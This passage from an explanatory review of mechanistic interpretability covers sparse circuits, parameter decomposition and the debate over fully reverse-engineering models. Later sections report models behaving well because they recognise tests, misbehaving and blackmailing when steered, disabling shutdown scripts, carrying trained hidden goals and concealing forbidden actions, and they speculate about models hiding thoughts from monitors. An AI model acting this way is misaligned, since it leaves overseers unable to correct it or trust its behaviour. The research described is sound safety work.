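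Sparse weights also don't remove superposition completely. In more complicated tasks, several nodes often share a concept and also serve other functions. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced a public tool for browsing one of the models on the website Neuronpedia, in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. In one example, a neuron has its strongest positive activations on the Python keyword "for" and its strongest negative ones on the function "sorted", and they had to label the two directions separately. They warned that the tool was not yet fully validated.

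### Bridges to an existing dense model

Since the most capable models are dense, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two with "bridges" between them, one before each attention layer and each MLP layer. In each bridge, an encoder translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder translates them back.

Training rewards the bridges for accurate translation. It also runs hybrids that start in one model and switch to the other partway through, and rewards the sparse model when a hybrid's predictions match the dense model's. With L layers, there are 2^L ways to choose which model runs each layer, too many to train on, so the team used only hybrids with a single switch.

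They tested the bridges on two four-layer sparse models, both linked to the same four-layer dense model. In the first sparse model, they found a channel that represents the type of quotation mark. They gave the models a string that opened with a double mark, worked out the change that would set this channel to its value for a single mark, and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In the second, they used the same method to test whether a line of Python should end in a colon, and the effect was weaker.

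These edits show that a channel in the sparse model corresponds to a direction that affects the dense model's output, but not that the dense model computes or uses that direction by the same steps. The researchers called the results preliminary. They suggested training bridged models on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, because this would take less compute than imitating a large model on everything.

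### Circuits that pruning invented

In February 2026, Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments on two-layer models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two tasks, although on a third the advantage was slight and one of the three sparse models had none. The circuits also looked interpretable. But Drori found four signs that they did not always show what the original model was doing:

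1. Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the word after a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods" had to be "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. The circuit was over 95% accurate with about 30 nodes. The sensible version of the task, with "she" and "he", needed about 10.
2. In the original model, one head attended strongly to the name. In the pruned model, it attended equally to every token and relied on value channels that respond only to names.
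3. Some nodes changed their meaning. One was positive for male names in the original model but negative for female names in the circuit.
4. Some circuits failed on slightly different sentences that the original model could handle.

For the fourth test, Drori used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two people always had opposite genders during pruning, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the original model was right 81% of the time, so it could not have been using the second method. Yet many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss found a circuit that used this method and got nearly all the same-gender sentences wrong.

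Pruning also produced circuits that relied on the rescaling step before the output. Removing most nodes shrinks the residual stream, so this step enlarges what remains and can exaggerate the effect of a few nodes. Holding the rescaling at its original values led to much larger circuits but did not reliably fix the problem with new sentences.

Drori used zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought that mean ablation, which Gao and colleagues had used, might have been more faithful. Mean ablation would have required about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. The results therefore don't refute OpenAI's circuits, and the bracket prediction held in an unpruned model. But the results show that a small circuit with a low loss may be an artifact of the search. Drori blamed the pruning method and drew no conclusion about sparse training.

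A reader who works on splitting up the weights of dense models had seen similar problems there. A search that can remove any set of nodes can pick ones whose effects cancel. Suppose one node adds 2 to an answer's score and another subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both look irrelevant, even though removing either alone would change it. The reader suggested letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to ablate, to expose such pairs.

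### Testing weights one at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied single weights instead of searching for circuits. They asked whether anyone can describe when a weight matters, over all the text a model might see. They set one weight in an MLP layer to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters, such as "the current token is a digit".

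To score a guess f, they compared the model's loss in four conditions. CE₀ is the loss of the original model and CE∅ the loss without the weight. CE_f is the loss when they restore the weight only where f is true, and CE_¬f the loss when they restore it only where f is false:

recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / (CE∅ − CE₀)

inverse = 1 − (CE_¬f − CE₀) / (CE∅ − CE₀)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it only on digits lowers the loss to 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere except on digits lowers the loss only to 2.009, the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse, which is 0.9 here. A weight counts as interpretable if the best guess about where it matters scores at least 0.75 and is true for no more than half of all tokens. A random guess that is true half the time would score about 0.5.

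They applied the test to one of OpenAI's sparse models, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's work, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. These are the percentages of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Text used to write the guess | New text | Ten new samples (robust rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
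| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

A weight counts toward the robust rate if its average score over ten new samples of text passes the threshold and is clearly better than chance. The paper's abstract gives a different range for sparse models, 12% to 31%. This range matches none of these columns, and the paper doesn't explain it. A workshop abstract for the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, which are the rates for a single sample of new text. The robust rates are the safest to quote, because many weights in the dense models passed on one sample by luck.

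By the strictest measure, about 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model have no reliable short description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that most of the parameters in the sparse models have explanations, but they count the zeros, which are about 99% of the weights and need no explanation. The comparison with dense models partly reflects the size of the effects, because few weights in the dense models have a large effect on their own and the test is least reliable for weights with small effects.

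The rates could also be too low, because the functions can only check nearby tokens. One weight in the quotation circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. A function that looked only at the current token scored −0.98 for this weight, but one that could look back eight tokens scored 0.83. The choice of language model also changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. Even a function that passes only describes when a weight matters, not what it does.

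Researchers can learn more about some neurons from their weights than from their activations. One neuron in OpenAI's model appears to detect numbers. It has only nine nonzero input weights, and separate weights respond to numbers with one, two and three digits.

### Splitting a dense network's weights

Parameter decomposition looks for similarly simple parts in an existing network. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed splitting a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, with each component as simple as possible and each input needing as few of them as possible. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reported that this method took too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings to be practical, and introduced a replacement. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq,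 Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a complete small language model.

Their method writes each table of weights as a sum of simple tables:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each term, or subcomponent, reads one direction (V) and writes to one direction (U). The table can be split into more terms than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. An extra term holds any remaining difference from the original weights.

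The two-neuron network shows what the method should find. Its hidden layer has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which split into two subcomponents:

- A, with rows (1, −1) and (0, 0)
- B, with rows (0, 0) and (−1, 1)

On the input (3, 1), the network needs only A. B gives the second neuron a sum of −2, which the ReLU turns into zero, so removing any part of B changes nothing. On (1, 3), the network needs only B. The network therefore has two separate routes, which multiplying the weights together had hidden.

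However, the original table also has the form UVᵀ, so the method could leave it whole and still use one subcomponent per input. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a penalty on each subcomponent that grows faster than the number of inputs that need it. For 100 inputs, half of each kind, the penalty per input is log₂(101), or about 6.7, if the table stays whole, and log₂(51), or about 5.7, if it is split into A and B.

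A second network learns to predict how much each subcomponent is needed for each input. To check these predictions, training removes random amounts of the subcomponents that the second network marked as unnecessary, and also lets an adversary choose the amounts that change the output most. The reader of Drori's post suggested this safeguard. It keeps two subcomponents that cancel each other from both being wrongly marked as unnecessary, because the adversary can remove just one and change the output.

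Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices, leaving out the embedding and unembedding, into subcomponents, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. Processing a token required 205 of them on average. Many of the subcomponents in attention layers spanned several heads, which fits the suspicion that a single head is often the wrong unit of analysis. As a proof of concept, the researchers also edited the parameters by hand to change one of the model's behaviours predictably.

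To measure how much of the model the subcomponents captured, they compared its loss with the losses the original model had passed through during training:

| Subcomponents left on | Loss | Share of training computation needed to reach that loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| The necessary ones, with random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the necessary ones | 2.94 to 3.02 | 8% to 12% |

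With only the necessary subcomponents, the model therefore predicts text about as well as it did a tenth of the way through training. The adversary can also still change the predictions greatly if it searches for long enough. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this change with KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical to the original ones. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. They argue that a faithful explanation need not survive every possible attack, but these figures mean that some supposedly unnecessary subcomponents matter in combination.

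Parameter decomposition lost less accuracy than transcoders for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both methods for the same goal, although the transcoders did worse when the test differed from their training. Some subcomponents still did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input was positive or negative, like Neuronpedia's neuron for "for" and "sorted".

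A reader commenting on the forum post *interpreting language model parameters* questioned the assumption that each part matters on only a few tokens. The circuits most worth finding, such as one for a model trying to hide what it is doing, might be active on many tokens. A method that rewards rarely used parts could then break up such a circuit or miss it.

Several groups have since tried to reduce the computation the approach needs or apply it to larger models. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) recovers only the parts that a model uses on a chosen set of data, which takes much less computation. Yan, Huang and colleagues also start from dense models in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), and object to the computation needed to train either a sparse model or a second network to explain a model.

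The largest models so far appear in *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which covers GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B. Its method learns activation features and weight components together, and evaluates each component at the weight matrix it comes from. This is more manageable than checking the whole model's output, but it tests less directly whether a component matters to that output. In GPT-2, the method broke down the attention heads in the indirect-object circuit into individual weight components.

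## The dispute over complete reverse engineering as a goal

Neel Nanda, who helped work out how a small transformer does modular addition, now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In a 2025 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". His interviewer, Wiblin, summed up Nanda's view by saying that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

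His team explained its reasons that December in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had replaced complete reverse engineering with a narrower approach: choose a problem that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. Asked whether this was giving up, they answered "In a strictly technical sense yes". They still regard reverse engineering as one bet among several and don't want everyone to stop working on it.

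Hendrycks and Hiscott had gone further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), which recommended giving the field fewer resources and planning on the assumption that it will fail. They were responding partly to *The Urgency of Interpretability*, in which, by their account, Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, defended the original aim within days of the DeepMind post. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he described as his personal opinion, he admitted that full understanding might be impossible but thought the potential benefits justified the attempt. At Anthropic, Olah's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) had presented the work on superposition as a foundation for larger goals. The company's researchers still study circuits, while a small team under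 Jack Lindsey also uses whatever methods work to investigate new models before release.

The dispute involves two separate questions: whether anyone can explain a large network completely, and whether safety work needs such an explanation. People who agree on one often disagree on the other.

### Explaining a large network completely

Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI models to the weather and the brain, which scientists study through high-level patterns because so many parts interact weakly. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of a leading model, whose weights fill terabytes, to a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, which would be a billionfold reduction. But circuits researchers never promised an explanation that short. Olah's imagined reverse compiler would produce code as long as an operating system's kernel.

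Their more serious objection is that any summary leaves out much of a model's complexity, which deals with cases that no simple rule covers and that are often the dangerous ones. As evidence, they list methods that had disappointing results, including the circuit analysis of Chinchilla, which took months of intensive work and produced only a partial explanation. This track record is better evidence than the analogies to systems like the atmosphere, because researchers can read and change every number in a network.

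Google DeepMind's reasons are more technical. Sparse autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing. Larger autoencoders reveal new concepts in what smaller ones left as error, so the error isn't just interference from superposition. Ablation gives misleading results when other components compensate for the ones removed. Current models also reason at length and use outside tools. An answer that follows 5,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 5,000 runs of the network, with a partly random choice of token after each, but a circuit for one next token covers only one run. The team also saw no sign that training models to be interpretable would become cheap enough for leading models.

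Gao bases his optimism on how much circuits have improved. The 26 attention heads in the indirect-object circuit have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. In the sparse models, half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours that he considers roughly as complicated. The test of the sparse models was also somewhat stricter, because it replaced ablated activations with their averages over all the training text. The earlier test used averages over similar sentences, which preserve whatever those sentences have in common.

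The comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because the earlier group had to explain a model that was not trained to be readable. Gao acknowledges this but guesses that the technique will extend to existing models. He hopes to build an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT series, and to learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

He also thinks the field can measure its progress. For example, if a label for a neuron is right, researchers should be able to replace the neuron's activations with those the label predicts without making the model worse. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he can think of. He takes this to mean there is plenty of room to improve, but the zeros also discourage researchers from using strict tests, since weaker ones produce more impressive papers.

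A reader of Gao's post questioned what "full understanding" could mean. No person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Given enough time, a person could perhaps answer any particular question about it, but to be certain of the answer, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which again requires all the detail. The backup heads in GPT-2 small, which matter only when the usual heads are missing, show that this problem occurs in practice. Without all the detail, a person could have a good argument but not certainty, and the reader didn't see why anyone would call that ambitious. The reader still liked most of the research and wanted it to continue.

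ARC has a definite standard, which is an estimate of performance deduced from the weights. Nobody has met it for the 432-parameter network, so the evidence so far favours the doubters. ARC attributes this partly to researchers preferring to understand a little about very complicated models rather than everything about slightly complicated ones. It considers explaining its networks practically a prerequisite for explaining a large language model, because language models can easily do the same tasks.

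### Detecting danger with a partial explanation

The pragmatic side's best example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them.

Lindsey's team used a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations. To find one, researchers run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as one that looks like a test and one that doesn't, and subtract one set of activations from the other. They then subtract a multiple of this difference from the activations while the model works on another task. When the team weakened the signal for "this is a test" in this way, Sonnet misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and the team had only a very incomplete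 idea of what was happening inside the model.

The vector may also have contained something related to misbehaviour and so caused the 8% itself. Nanda's team doubts this but considers it an important alternative explanation to check. Several other vectors stopped Sonnet from mentioning that it was in a test without making it resort to blackmail, so the result depends on which vector researchers choose.

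Researchers have also used partial methods to find a hidden goal that Marks and colleagues had trained into a model, without being told what the goal was. Nanda's team admires the study, but notes that the searchers had the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents, so a good search of the text could reveal part of the answer.

In both cases there was something to find, but showing that a model has no dangerous property is much harder, because researchers have to rule out everything they haven't explained. The indirect-object circuit reproduced nearly all of GPT-2 small's right answers but few of its errors, and a safety auditor would care most about the errors. Nanda concedes that he sees no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give guarantees. His team thinks networks have some clear structure that drives most behaviour and a long tail of messy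 rules of thumb. They are willing to ignore the tail, or to put limits on how much it can matter.

ARC's method is meant for rare failures. If a model does something harmful on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of catching it. An estimate deduced from the weights wouldn't depend on the tests including such an input. ARC expects that even partial success at its ambitious goal could be useful in practice.

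Another argument for deeper understanding is that models may learn to hide their misbehavior. A reader of Gao's post pointed out that if developers find a warning signal inside a model and train against it, they also reward misbehavior that doesn't produce the signal. A second reader suggested that a model might in effect encrypt its thoughts. The first reader expected a full explanation to hold up better, because developers could trace the misbehavior to its cause and correct it there. These arguments concern future systems, and a model able to disguise a simple signal might also make its circuits harder to read.

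### Probes, prompts and written reasoning

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property such as harmful intent. It multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results, and a high total means the property is probably present. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", a boring technique that works. He wants a portfolio of methods, each adding some confidence that a system is safe.

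His team reached this view after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Their prediction that a probe built on the autoencoder's readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe mostly turned out to be false. They cite one partial exception, a study in which such features helped to detect personal information, but even there the features did worse on English text alone. The team concluded that autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but that researchers who know what they are looking for do better to collect examples of it.

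Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on a series of maths problems after warning it that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow, rather than trying to preserve itself. When the researchers stated that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied. This explanation may not cover other models, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

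OpenAI made a similar comparison when it announced its sparse models in November 2025. It said that reading a model's chain of thought was immediately useful for noticing behaviour such as deception, and conceded that mechanistic interpretability had "so far been less immediately useful". But it also said that relying entirely on this written reasoning was brittle, since the reasoning may stop being informative. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, cites evidence that such reasoning is already an unreliable guide to what a model is doing, and argues that deeper checks are therefore needed.

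Gao compares using simple tools to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each printout adds a little information, and the programmer may end up with the wrong picture. A proper debugger, he says, quickly exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. He adds that a fix nobody understands can fail without warning when the next model works differently. Nanda's team used to believe that methods based on a model's internals were inherently more rigorous, but no longer does. In the team's experience, any method can mislead, and rigour comes from trying to prove one's own explanation wrong.

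Nanda's team admits that judging research by measurable tasks also has a risk. A lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts like "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test and still miss real deception. A reader of the team's post objected more broadly that the most important discoveries come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how theirs would be used. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, but thinks too many interpretability researchers already prefer it.

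The discovery of induction heads supports the case for curiosity-driven research. Christopher Potts of Stanford, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits it with leading to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. That is a practical benefit, though it helped people build AI systems rather than check whether they were safe.

### Circuit tracing in published safety assessments

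The Sonnet 4.5 result didn't come from tracing a circuit, but Anthropic did try attribution graphs when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6. *System Card: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) lists them among the "practical tools" Anthropic experimented with, alongside autoencoder features and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). The card's abstract doesn't say that the graphs found anything other tests had missed.

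Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) devoted a section to the model's internals, covering destructive actions, attempts to cover up wrongdoing, and unstated awareness of being tested. *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of the card, reports that features for concealment and rule-breaking were often active during forbidden actions even when the written reasoning showed no sign of either. It also reports that a 24-hour review before internal release, which included interpretability researchers, missed the most concerning behaviours.

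If the summary is right, examining the internals revealed something that reading the chain of thought would have missed. But this took much less work than tracing a full circuit. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same set of notes, says the features came from one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and Anthropic used gradients to pick out the ones that influenced the output. This resembles the first step of a trace, but it doesn't follow the causes back to the input. A probe trained on examples of concealment might have worked as well.

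Circuit tracing has a better record of suggesting ideas. Google DeepMind credits cross-layer transcoders with revealing that models plan ahead without writing the plan down, something researchers might not have thought to probe for. The team also recommends attribution graphs as a standard tool for models that already have trained transcoders, since most of the cost is in the training.

### Handing the labour to AI systems

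Much of the early doubt about circuits concerned the hours of human work they required, but AI systems can now do some of that work. Nanda's team reports that AI agents can carry out some kinds of investigation. One reader of Gao's post proposed judging a research programme by where it could lead after ten years of work and a great deal of AI labour. By that standard, taking a day to explain each of three small circuits looks less discouraging.

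More labour would help most where the method works and the only problem is the number of neurons, as in the early layers of InceptionV1. It is less clear that it would help with ARC's network, whose weights are few enough to print on a page. It also would not remove the error that sparse autoencoders leave, unless the AI systems invented better methods too.

Someone also has to check the explanations, because language models that interpreted weights in 2026 sometimes answered from memory and were wrong. Gao's test of labels could catch some of these mistakes automatically. It is harder to know whether to trust the system doing the interpreting. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that if researchers could be fairly sure one generation of AI wasn't sabotaging them, this might help them trust the next, though he wasn't sure it would.

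A correct explanation might still be usable only by another AI system. The reader who questioned what full understanding means specified that a person should be able to answer questions about the model without handing them to another system. ARC requires only that an algorithm can produce accurate estimates, so it calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but "perhaps not" interpretability.
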